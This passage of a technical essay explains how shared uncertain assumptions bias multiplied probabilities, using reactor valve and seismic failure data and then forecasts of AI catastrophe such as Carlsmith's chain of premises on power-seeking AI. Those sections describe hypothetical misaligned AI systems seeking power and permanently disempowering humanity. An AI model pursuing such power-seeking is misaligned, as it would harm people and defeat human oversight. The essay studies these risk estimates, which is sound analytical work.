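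Suppose that half of all valves of one type have a failure probability of 0.0005 and the other half 0.0015, and that each plant installs two at random. A quarter of the plants get two good valves, a quarter get two bad ones, and half get one of each. The average probability that both valves fail is 1.00 × 10⁻⁶, which is exactly what separate draws give. Using a single draw for both valves gives 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, which is 25% too high because it leaves out the mixed pairs that half the plants have. In this case, Wilson and Hunt's recommendation is correct.

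Their further claim, that separate draws still overstate the risk, holds in fewer cases. If the analyst knows that a plant has one good valve and one bad one, but not which is which, the probability that both fail is 0.0005 × 0.0015, or 0.75 × 10⁻⁶. Separate draws overstate this by a third. Something similar happens if a plant's log records the total number of failures for two valves but not which valve failed. The log fixes their average, so if one valve is worse than average, the other must be better. Without information of this kind, separate draws do not overstate the mean, although the true frequency will often be below it.

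Analysts were already arguing about such questions in the 1980s. In 1984 Virolainen published an article on common-cause failures and statistical dependence whose title included the words "disagreement in interpretation of data". *Uncertainty analysis of reactor safety systems with statistically correlated failure data* (1985) noted that most fault-tree evaluations had used uncorrelated data, and introduced CORRELATE, a program that includes the correlation without Monte Carlo simulation. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Generalized Knowledge Dependence with Application to Human Reliability*, Cooke and Waij (1986) argued that the independence assumed in standard simulations often does not hold. Their sampling method could correlate failure probabilities positively or negatively, so it also covers cases like the plant with one good valve and one bad one.

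### Splitting the variance

Most failure data mix ignorance with real differences, and a simple model shows what to do with the mixture. Let M be the average failure probability for this type of valve, which the analyst does not know exactly. Valves A and B differ from it by D₁ and D₂:

X₁ = M + D₁

X₂ = M + D₂

If the differences average zero and are independent of each other and of M, every term containing a D drops out of the mean of the product:

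E(X₁X₂) = E(M²) = E(M)² + Var(M)

Now let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the failure probability of a single valve, and let ρ be the fraction of that variance that comes from M. Then

E(X₁X₂) = μ² + ρσ²

A single draw sets ρ to 1, and separate draws set it to 0. In the 1981 data, μ² is 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ and σ² is 3.75 × 10⁻⁶.

| Shared fraction of the variance, ρ | Mean probability that both valves fail | Ratio to separate draws |
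|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |

With these data, separate draws understate the mean by a factor of more than 1.1 once the shared fraction ρ exceeds 0.06. If an analyst has to choose between the two extremes, a single draw gives a result closer to the correct mean, in relative terms, when ρ is above about 0.38. In general, this threshold is 1/(1 + √R), where R is the ratio for full correlation. The threshold falls as the distribution widens, reaching 0.27 for a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, which weakens the case for separate draws.

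Real differences between components do not always justify separate draws either. Suppose that uncertainty about the industry average accounts for 20% of the variance, differences between plants for 50%, and differences between valves in the same plant for 30%. Two valves in the same plant share the first two sources of variance, so ρ is 0.7 and the ratio is 2.2. Two valves in different plants share only the first, so ρ is 0.2 and the ratio is 1.3. Wilson and Hunt's advice would be roughly right for the second pair but wrong by more than a factor of two for the first, although both pairs take their data from the same distribution.

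#### Can records show how much is shared?

In principle, analysts could estimate the individual part from the scatter in failure counts. Suppose plants test 1,000 valves 100 times each, which takes about eight years at one test a month. With the 1981 mean, each valve fails 0.15 times on average. The variance of the count is also about 0.15 if all the valves have the same failure probability, but about 0.19 if all of σ² reflects differences between valves. Chance would typically move the lower figure by about 0.014, so the records could just reveal the difference. But the plants would have to keep a separate count for each valve, because the pooled total would be about 150 failures in 100,000 demands in either case.

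More data reduce the analyst's ignorance but not the real differences between components, so ρ falls as the record grows. The industry record for emergency diesel generators contains 214 failures, enough to estimate the average failure rate to within about 7%. If individual generators differ by much more than that, even within a plant, separate draws are close to correct. No records exist of a sound, closed check valve rupturing under pressure, so nearly all of the uncertainty about that rate is ignorance and ρ should be close to 1. Wilson and Hunt's rule is therefore probably easier to defend for diesel generators, which need little correction, than for check valve ruptures, which need the most.

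Analysts often assume identical rates because different rates are harder to model. In *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) acknowledge that components in different states of health would clearly not fail at the same rate, but they keep the assumption because the formulas otherwise become much more complicated.

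#### Why one number is not enough for three components

For two valves, the analyst needs only ρ and the variance, but for three, the analyst also needs a term that depends on skewness. CORRELATE left this term out because it used a second-order Taylor expansion, which is exact for a product of two probabilities but not three. For three fully correlated lognormal probabilities with an error factor of 5, a second-order expansion gives a ratio of 5.8, while the true ratio is 18.

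"Half shared" can also mean different things. Failure rates often vary by multiples, so an analyst may prefer to multiply a shared factor by an individual one. If each factor supplies half of the variance of the logarithm, the ratio for the 1981 valves is 1.6 instead of 1.8. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, make the general point that one can learn rather little from a correlation coefficient about how two quantities are related unless the form of the relationship is also known. The exact split matters more for larger sets. With three valves and an error factor of 5, the ratio in the multiplicative version is 18 at full correlation and 4.2 when half is shared.

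### Earthquakes: shared shaking and shared ignorance

Earthquake risk studies have faced a similar choice between full correlation and none. They describe each component by its fragility, the probability that it fails at a given strength of shaking. When they assume "zero correlation", they multiply the fragilities of redundant components at each strength, then average the results, weighted by how often earthquakes of that strength occur. This still accounts for one earthquake shaking every component at once, and assumes only that the components have nothing else in common.

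Similar components usually share more than the earthquake itself. Two pumps on the same floor feel the same motion, which can be harsher or milder than the strength of the earthquake suggests. They may have the same weak anchor bolts, and engineers may have overestimated the strength of both with the same calculation. Only the engineers' error is a state-of-knowledge correlation. The shared floor motion is a physical dependence, as in a common-cause failure. Seismic correlation therefore includes more than state-of-knowledge correlation, so its size cannot settle Wilson and Hunt's dispute.

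A research programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory between 1977 and 1982 modelled these dependences with a correlation coefficient for each pair of components. This method needed too much data and computing for routine use, so Michael Bohn, who applied the programme's results to two plants, proposed a rule of thumb that treats identical components in the same place as fully correlated and all others as uncorrelated. *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues, 2017) reports that almost every seismic study since has used this rule, although few practitioners have accepted it without some concern. *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, 2026) reports that EPRI recommends a similar rule, with a correlation of 1 for identical, redundant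 equipment and 0 for everything else.

#### Two tanks with partly shared uncertainty

Budnitz and colleagues recommend a method that Reed, McCann and others proposed in 1985. The analyst splits the uncertainty about each component's strength into a common part and an individual part, as with M and D, except that the parts are factors multiplied together. The analyst makes this split twice, once for ignorance and once for chance.

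Their example, which Korlapati and colleagues use to check their own program, has two identical water tanks standing near each other. The system fails only if both tanks fail. Each has an even chance of surviving a peak ground acceleration of 0.7 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The standard deviation of the logarithm of its strength is 0.30 for ignorance and 0.20 for chance, and the common part of each is 0.15. Variances add, so the total is 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.13, of which 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 is common. The logarithms of the two strengths therefore have a correlation of about 0.35. With these inputs, the probability that both tanks fail is as follows:

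| Peak ground acceleration | One given tank fails | Both fail, no correlation | Both fail, correlation 0.35 | Both fail, full correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 0.94% | 0.009% | 0.06% | 0.94% |
| 0.5 g | 18% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 1.0 g | 84% | 70% | 73% | 84% |

The rule of thumb would put these tanks in the last column. At 0.5 g this overstates the probability of losing both by a factor of three, while assuming no correlation understates it by a factor of nearly two. At 1.0 g the choice hardly matters, since both tanks will probably fail. Experts at a 2011 workshop for the project judged that the assumed correlation affects results most when a component's chance of failing is between about 5% and 25–35%. They expected correlation to matter little in the weakest shaking, because failures there tend to come from peculiarities of individual items.

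If the tanks in the example shared only ignorance and not chance variation, the correlation would be 0.17 and the probability of losing both at 0.5 g would be 4.3%. Sharing the chance variation too raises that probability to 5.7%, so shared ignorance accounts for a little under half of the increase over 3.1%.

#### Results for three components

Budnitz and colleagues also compared the assumptions for sets of three components, using fragilities and earthquake frequencies from representative studies. The table gives the frequency of all three failing, in 10⁻⁶ per year.

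| Components | No correlation | Partial | Full correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, side by side | 1.02 | 1.15 | 4.16 |
| Identical, on different floors | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Different, side by side | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Different, on different floors | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

If the partial figures are right, the rule of thumb overstates the frequency by a factor of 3.6 for identical components side by side and understates it by a third for different components side by side.

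The partial figure for identical neighbours lies only 4% of the way from no correlation to full correlation, while the figure for different neighbours lies almost halfway. This is odd, because identical components should have at least as much in common as different ones. Either the inputs differ in ways that matter more than the similarity, or the numerical integration is imprecise. Budnitz and colleagues blame the integration for a smaller anomaly in the last row, where the partial figure falls below the one for no correlation. The comparison shows that the correlation assumption can change the answer severalfold, but it is weak evidence that the true dependence between identical neighbours is close to zero.

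The common parts also have to be estimated by judgement. The project had hoped to estimate them from shake-table tests and from equipment that had been through earthquakes, but the records were inadequate. Many tests stopped before anything failed or involved only one item, and few plants or factories had experienced shaking strong enough to be informative. Budnitz and colleagues concede that no rules or empirical data exist for assigning the common fractions.

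Soga, Higo and Miura (2022), in *Theoretical comparison of models for a seismically induced joint failure probability*, proved that the 1985 method is a special case of the older Livermore model. The 1985 method allows only non-negative correlations and, in its original form, only factors common to two components at a time. It also becomes slow as the number of components grows, whereas standard software can now evaluate the Livermore model efficiently. Soga and colleagues therefore recommend the Livermore model. This removes the computing problem that led to the rule of thumb, but the analyst still has to supply a correlation for every pair of components, which better mathematics cannot provide.

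#### When any one failure is enough

Correlation lowers the risk if the system fails when any one component fails. For such a group, Budnitz and colleagues calculated 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per year with no correlation, 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ with partial correlation and 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ with full correlation. Full correlation is the optimistic assumption here because the components tend to fail in the same earthquakes, so fewer earthquakes cause a system failure.

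Seismic studies often assume full correlation without stating it. They represent a family of similar components by its weakest member and assume that the whole family fails when that member does. Korlapati and colleagues found that this can understate the risk when several members are about equally strong and the plant needs all of them. An analyst therefore has to check whether the components back each other up before calling full correlation "conservative".

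### What can be bounded when the dependence is unknown

Even if nobody can estimate ρ, the analyst can calculate the highest and lowest possible means. For the 1981 valves, this requires assuming that each valve's state-of-knowledge distribution is right and that the failures are independent once both failure probabilities are known. The mean for the pair is highest when the two probabilities always rise and fall together, which gives the single-draw figure of 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. It is lowest when a high value for one valve always goes with an equally extreme low value for the other. Under the matching lognormal distribution, the product in that case is always the square of the median, 0.86 × 10⁻⁶. If the analyst can rule out negative correlation, the lower limit rises to 2.25 × 10⁻⁶.

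A single draw gives a mean at least as high as any other dependence between the failure probabilities. The same is true for larger sets of like components and for sums of cut sets. This supports Wilson and Hunt's description of the standard method as conservative, but it also gives a practical reason to keep it. An analyst can run the model once with grouped draws and once with separate draws, and doesn't need to settle the value of ρ if both results lead to the same decision.

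When the analyst knows less about the failure probabilities, the assumed correlation may not affect the result. Suppose the analyst knows only that each valve's failure probability lies between 0.0002 and 0.005. The probability that both fail then lies between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, whether or not the valves share a value. Ferson and colleagues note that dependence usually makes no difference to a calculation with two inputs if one of them is known only as a range.

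The limits are much wider if the failures themselves may be physically dependent. Fréchet's bounds, which need only the probability of each event, are

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

For the two valves, this gives a range from 0 to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The upper limit is 250 times the single-draw figure, and it applies if one valve never fails without the other.

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, also distinguish dependence between events from dependence between the events' uncertain probabilities. They write that analysts generally assume the uncertain probabilities are independent and that, as far as they know, the issue has received little attention. They overlook the nuclear literature, where coupled sampling goes back to 1975. In their main example, a fault tree for a pressure tank with six components,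 they vary the dependence between events. The probability that the tank fails is between 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ if the events are independent, and between 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ if their dependence is completely unknown. The lower limit changes little because most of the probability comes from one relay that can cause the failure by itself.

In a second version of the example, the three relays have uncertain failure probabilities based on limited data, and the tank's failure probability must be no more than 10⁻⁴. If the events are independent, the chance that the tank meets this requirement is at least 96.9%. If their dependence is unknown, the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, which is too wide a range to help decide whether to approve the tank. That decision requires at least rough knowledge of the physical dependence. When Miralles-Dolz and colleagues specified part of the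 dependence, the lower limit rose to 88%.

Pedroni and Zio (2013), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Fault Tree Models with Dependent Basic Events*, bounded both kinds of dependence in another tree with six basic events. Both had significant effects, but they concluded that physical dependence, if present, would probably overwhelm the effect of shared ignorance. Physical dependence can also be very hard to estimate. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a system of four redundant components with 36 recorded failure events, 35 that disabled one component and one that disabled two. The estimated share of events that disable all four is 0.1% under one reasonable prior distribution and 2.5% under another. These estimates differ by a factor of 23, whereas moving ρ from 0 to 1 changes the mean for the 1981 valves by a factor of 2.7.

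## A chain of premises about AI catastrophe: when the steps share an assumption

Forecasters sometimes estimate the probability of a catastrophe the way a fault-tree program evaluates a minimal cut set. They list the steps that must all happen, give each a probability and multiply. The steps are different events, so they don't share a single failure rate as two identical valves do. But one uncertain proposition can raise or lower the probabilities of several steps at once, and multiplying their average probabilities then gives the wrong answer for much the same reason as it does for the valves.

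In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) uses a much-discussed chain of premises to estimate the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can no longer control. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". In this argument, a misaligned system is one that would seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

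| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
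| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit every premise. In a May 2022 note, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. Raising premise 5 alone from 40% to 80% would bring the product to 10.3%.

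These figures are one researcher's opinions from 2021 and 2022. AI has advanced so much since then that 65% for premise 1 is out of date. Changing only that figure, to 100%, gives a product of 7.9%, but the other figures may need to change too. If premise 1 comes true early because progress was fast, researchers have had less time to solve the problem in premise 3.

### Three steps and one assumption

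A smaller chain shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose three steps must all happen. Each has a probability of 0.9 if the assumption holds and 0.1 if it does not, and the forecaster considers the assumption 50% likely. Once the forecaster knows whether the assumption holds, the steps are independent.

The average probability of each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

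The correct calculation works out the whole chain under each possibility and then takes the average:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 0.365

So multiplying the averages understates the probability by a factor of 2.9. With six steps of the same kind, the factor is 17, because the product of the averages falls to 0.016 while the correct probability is still 0.27.

The forecaster can also get the right answer one step at a time, by updating as with the two valves:

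1. Step 1 has a probability of 0.5.
2. Step 1 is nine times as likely if the assumption holds, so once it has happened, the probability of the assumption rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.
3. After both steps, the probability of the assumption is about 0.99, and step 3 has a probability of 0.89.

The product of 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 is 0.365. Multiplication therefore works for a chain like this, as long as the later numbers are high enough.

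A simulation can give a wrong result even if every input looks reasonable. If the program draws 0.9 or 0.1 separately for each step, all three steps get the high value in only one trial in eight, and the mean is 0.125. The other seven trials in eight give a result below 0.1. If the program instead decides once per trial whether the assumption holds, only half of the trials give a result that low. Separate draws therefore lower the mean and make a small risk look more likely.

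### Did Carlsmith's numbers include the update?

Each premise after the first is conditional on the earlier ones, so Carlsmith's multiplication is valid if the numbers are conditional probabilities. But a forecaster asked for a probability given premises 1 to 3 can still give the number they had in mind before supposing those premises were true. Carlsmith warned that forecasters may find it hard to imagine updating on earlier premises and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

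Suppose the figures of 40%, 65% and 40% for premises 3 to 5 were averages that ignored such updates. Suppose also that all three premises depend on whether governments and companies handle AI badly, which is 50% likely.

| Premise | If they handle AI badly | If they handle it well | Average | Correct conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 85% | 45% | 65% | 75% |
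| 5 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 54% |

With the correct conditional probabilities, the estimated probability that all six premises are true rises from 5.1% to 8.0%. The assumption in this example shifts each premise's probability up or down by 20 percentage points, which is a modest disagreement for a subject like this.

A forecaster who moves only halfway from 0.5 to the correct figure for each of steps 2 and 3 gets about 0.23 for the whole three-step chain, which is still more than a third too low.

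An appendix to Carlsmith's report allows one check. It merges the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The 35% is the chance that alignment is hard if APS systems are possible, whether or not there are strong incentives to build them. In the longer version, incentives have a probability of 80%, and alignment is hard in 40% of those cases. For the two versions to agree, the chance of hard alignment without strong incentives must be 15%:

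0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%

Carlsmith allowed for a dependence between premises 2 and 3, but the appendix includes no such check on premises 3 to 5, where a shared assumption seems most likely to matter. In a published exchange about the report, however, Carlsmith mentioned considering a higher figure for premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than the original 40% implied.

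Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises and got results from about 1% to 40%. Sampling the premises from distributions narrowed this range, but according to a footnote, this sampling misses some correlations. Drawing a separate failure rate for each valve narrows the range in the same way.

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and correct for the shared assumption twice. In the three-step chain, the figures 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 already account for it. Putting a distribution around each figure and making the three values rise and fall together would raise the mean of their product from 0.365 to about 0.40. Grouped draws are right for valves because the analyst's distribution for each valve does not assume that the other has failed.

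### An essay that sampled each step separately

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bates applied simulation to Carlsmith's steps. The contest's sponsor put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is invented, while Bates argued for about 1.6%.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's steps, but took it as given that advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

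The sampling method came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humans have found no alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 trials, the program picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another respondent's for the second, and so on, then multiplied the answers together. A single trial might therefore combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about whether humans could stop a misbehaving system.

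The mean result was 9.65%. About half of the trials gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which is calculated by converting each of the 5,000 results to odds, taking the 5,000th root of their product and converting that back to a probability.

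#### What happens if each respondent's answers stay together

Each respondent here is equivalent to a correlation group. To preserve the correlation, a program would pick one respondent per trial and use all of that person's answers. At a reader's suggestion, Bates multiplied each respondent's answers together and compared the results with those from mixing answers across respondents.

| | Answers mixed across respondents | Each respondent's own answers |
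|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers lowered the mean by a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.6 in the example with premises 3 to 5. The 1.8 comes from real answers, but some respondents skipped questions, so the two columns do not use exactly the same data. Bates accepted that correlation might be lowering the result by about 50%, but did not think this would overturn an analysis whose uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

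Another reader illustrated the problem with two forecasters. One gives each of six steps a 10% chance, for a total of one in a million. The other gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%. Someone who trusts them equally should put the risk at about 47%. But drawing each step's probability from either forecaster at random gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most trials contain several of the 10% answers. This happens even if both forecasters conditioned their own answers correctly. If the first step happens, that is evidence for the forecaster who expected it, so the weight on the other should fall from 50% to about 9% before anyone averages their answers for the second step.

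Bates had listed correlated steps as a weakness of the method and offered two defences. First, the survey answers were more correlated than chance would produce, but most of the correlation involved a single step, the difficulty of alignment. Second, merging the most closely related steps, which reduced the model from six steps to four, left the geometric mean almost unchanged. Multiplying each respondent's own answers is a more direct check, because it shows the combined effect of all the correlations on the mean.

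Whether 17.3% is the better estimate depends on why the answers are correlated, which cannot be determined from the survey. The correlation belongs in the calculation if it arises because some respondents expect AI to advance suddenly, which would make several steps more likely. But if some respondents simply tend to give high numbers whatever the question, keeping the correlation could overstate the risk.

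#### Most of the drop comes from the type of average

Correlation explains the fall from 17.3% to 9.6%, but the further fall to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of the odds. Readers objected that this average does not give fair betting odds. In one of their examples, a player wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%, so a ticket that pays $1 for a win is worth 25 cents. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of only about 9%, and someone who sold tickets at 9 cents would lose money on average. The insurer of the two valves needed the ordinary mean for the same reason.

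Bates defended the geometric mean as a reasonable way to combine forecasts, but insisted that the spread of the results mattered more than any average. The geometric mean is sensitive to a few very low answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

The essay's claim about spread is better supported than its headline figure. Even when each respondent's answers are kept together, the geometric mean is far below the ordinary mean, so many respondents must have given low totals and a few very high ones. But that spread reflects how much respondents disagree about the risk, which may differ from how the risk varies across possible worlds.

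### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of such chains call the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the name using a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president and gave each a 50% chance, which made the overall chance about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the chance on prediction markets was 74%.

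Yudkowsky blamed Silver's error mainly on a failure to update. Someone who imagines Trump winning the early contests should also imagine that he is a stronger candidate than the polls suggested, but few people update on an imagined surprise as much as they would on a real one. Chains also mislead because forecasters often overlook alternative routes to the same outcome, and because they tend to avoid probabilities near 100%, so listing more stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

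The 74% does not prove the original 2% was wrong. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style article on the argument, allows that a low advance estimate might have been reasonable. Both numbers could be right if the stages shared an assumption. Suppose Trump had a 90% chance of passing each stage if he was a strong candidate and a 10% chance otherwise, and the prior probability that he was strong was 3.8%. His chance of passing all six stages is then 2%, and his chance of passing the last two after passing the first four is 81%. The correct conditional probabilities for the six stages are about 13%, 31%, 71%, 87%, 90% and 90%. Silver's six equal figures gave nearly the same overall probability but a very different forecast for anyone still relying on them in March.

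#### Soares's criticism of Carlsmith

Soares (2021), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the criticism to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares argued that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

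For the three-premise version, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Soares's rough answers to the six-premise version came to 69%. Soares took the drop as a sign of making the same mistake despite trying to avoid it. Soares reasoned that if the first surprising steps in a list come true, some underlying force probably produced them, and that force should make the remaining steps very likely.

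The claim that the format drove Carlsmith's answer is harder to support. If it had, the three-premise version should have given a much higher figure than the six-premise version's 5.1%. It gave 4.6%, when it should be slightly higher because it also covers catastrophes that happen without strong incentives, but rounding could explain so small a gap. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Carlsmith tried to make the versions consistent and admitted he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

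Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from direct disagreements. Soares expected developers to deploy systems that were obviously unsafe, and doubted that governments would respond well to an early disaster, since they had done little after the coronavirus pandemic to prevent the next one. Carlsmith expected years of useful experience with weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrived. Correcting for correlation could not have closed the gap, because even if Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 were certain once premise 3 was true, his total would be only about 20%.

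*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a forum post, looks for shared assumptions in the estimates that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for its premises. Reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that misaligned systems would succeed in taking over. The post suggests that a general expectation of sudden jumps could explain both. A belief that incentives usually outweigh caution could also raise the estimates for both premises 2 and 4. The correlations are weak evidence because there were so few reviewers, and the post warns against relying on its statistical test.

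### In defence of breaking a forecast into steps

Multiplying the conditional probabilities in a chain gives exactly the right answer, so Yudkowsky went too far when he advised against multiplying stages at all. The alternative is to guess the total directly, which can make it easy to overlook that several unlikely things all have to happen.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work an egregious example. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that the probabilities in his estimate were already conditional, and he wanted more evidence about how well such estimates perform before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had used this approach all the time. That is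 only an anecdote, but those forecasters had a record of accurate predictions.

Another commenter showed why even careful conditioning is difficult. On Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being successfully frozen and staying frozen. If that happened, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. No step in the list mentioned the size of the industry, so a forecaster going through the steps in order could easily miss this connection.

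Carlsmith proposed a remedy in replies that appear alongside Soares's comments: if an underlying factor makes several premises more likely, make that factor a premise. In Silver's forecast, the factor would be whether Trump was an effective campaigner. In the three-step chain, it is the shared assumption, and the calculation becomes

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645

This is almost all of the correct 0.365. The forecaster no longer has to update from step to step, because each 0.9 already takes the assumption as true. The remaining 0.0005 comes from cases where the assumption is false but all three steps happen anyway. Leaving out such cases can cause a larger error. If each step had a 50% chance without the assumption, these cases would add 0.0625, and the chain above would miss about 15% of the total.

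The method also requires the forecaster to identify the factor. Carlsmith's candidates were a sudden increase in AI capabilities, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. The last is unusual because it concerns whose reasoning to trust. Carlsmith saw no strong reason for the difficulty of alignment to be linked, in the world itself, to when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. The link was mostly in the forecaster's knowledge, because discovering that the pessimists were right about one of these would be a reason to trust them about the others. This makes the link mostly a state-of-knowledge correlation rather than a common-cause failure.

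A forecaster can put a number on this possibility directly. Someone who gives Soares's 77% a one-in-ten chance of being the right estimate, and otherwise accepts 5%, should put the risk at

0.1 × 77% + 0.9 × 5% = 12%

More than half of this probability comes from the view that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong, just as most of the mean for two valves can come from failure rates that the analyst considers unlikely. Averaging each premise separately would hide that contribution. If the forecaster used the same weights to average each of the three premises in the short version and then multiplied the averages, the answer would be only about 7.6%.

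### When the bias runs the other way

With two identical valves, ignoring the correlation can only lower the mean. A chain of different events has no such guarantee. If the probabilities of two steps are X and Y, and both depend on an uncertain assumption, the mean probability that both happen is

E(XY) = E(X)E(Y) + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the assumption moves both probabilities in the same direction and negative if it moves them in opposite directions. For identical valves, the covariance equals the variance.

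Bates gave an example of opposite directions. Researchers might first achieve advanced AI by copying a human brain in software. If this is feasible, advanced AI is more likely to arrive, but aligning it may be easier because the copy would start with human values. Suppose, for illustration, that brain copying is 50% likely to be feasible:

| | Copying is feasible | Copying is not feasible | Average |
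|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Alignment is hard | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 18% | 30% | 24% |

Multiplying the averages gives 28%, which overstates the correct 24% by about a sixth. The error can be much larger. If one step in the three-step chain responds to the shared assumption in the opposite direction from the other two, the correct probability is 4.5%, but the product of the averages is still 12.5%.

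#### Several routes to the same outcome

A shared assumption also has the opposite effect if one success is enough. Suppose three research programmes could each solve the alignment problem, and each has a 90% chance if current ideas about how AI systems learn are roughly right and a 10% chance if they are wrong. Both possibilities are equally likely, so each programme has an average chance of 50%. Treating the programmes as independent gives

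1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

for the chance that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is

1 − (0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) = 0.635

The programmes tend to fail together, so having three protects less than it seems to. Doubling the number to six would raise the first figure to 98% but the correct one only to 73%. The same calculation applies to a list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who argues that the danger is high because there are many routes to it will overstate the chance that at least one happens if they treat the routes as independent.

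#### A chain of conditions for survival

A pessimist can also multiply too many uncertain steps. Soares suggested that forecasters should describe both catastrophe and survival as chains of steps. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. His illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. If it had even a 20% chance in those cases, the total would rise to 38%.

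If the conditions for survival depend on a shared assumption, multiplying their average probabilities understates the chance of survival. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a fictional dialogue, raises this possibility. A pessimist argues that two dozen things might change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that people could not prepare for all of them on the first try. The other speaker asks whether this argument is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

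The chance of solving every problem depends on how closely the problems are related. If researchers have a 90% chance of solving each of 24 independent problems, they have only an 8% chance of solving them all. But success may depend mainly on whether they understand how the systems work. Suppose the chance of solving each problem is 99% if they do and 81% if they do not, with both possibilities equally likely. The average for each problem is still 90%, but the chance of solving all 24 is about 40%.

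## Attack steps and safeguards in quantitative AI risk models

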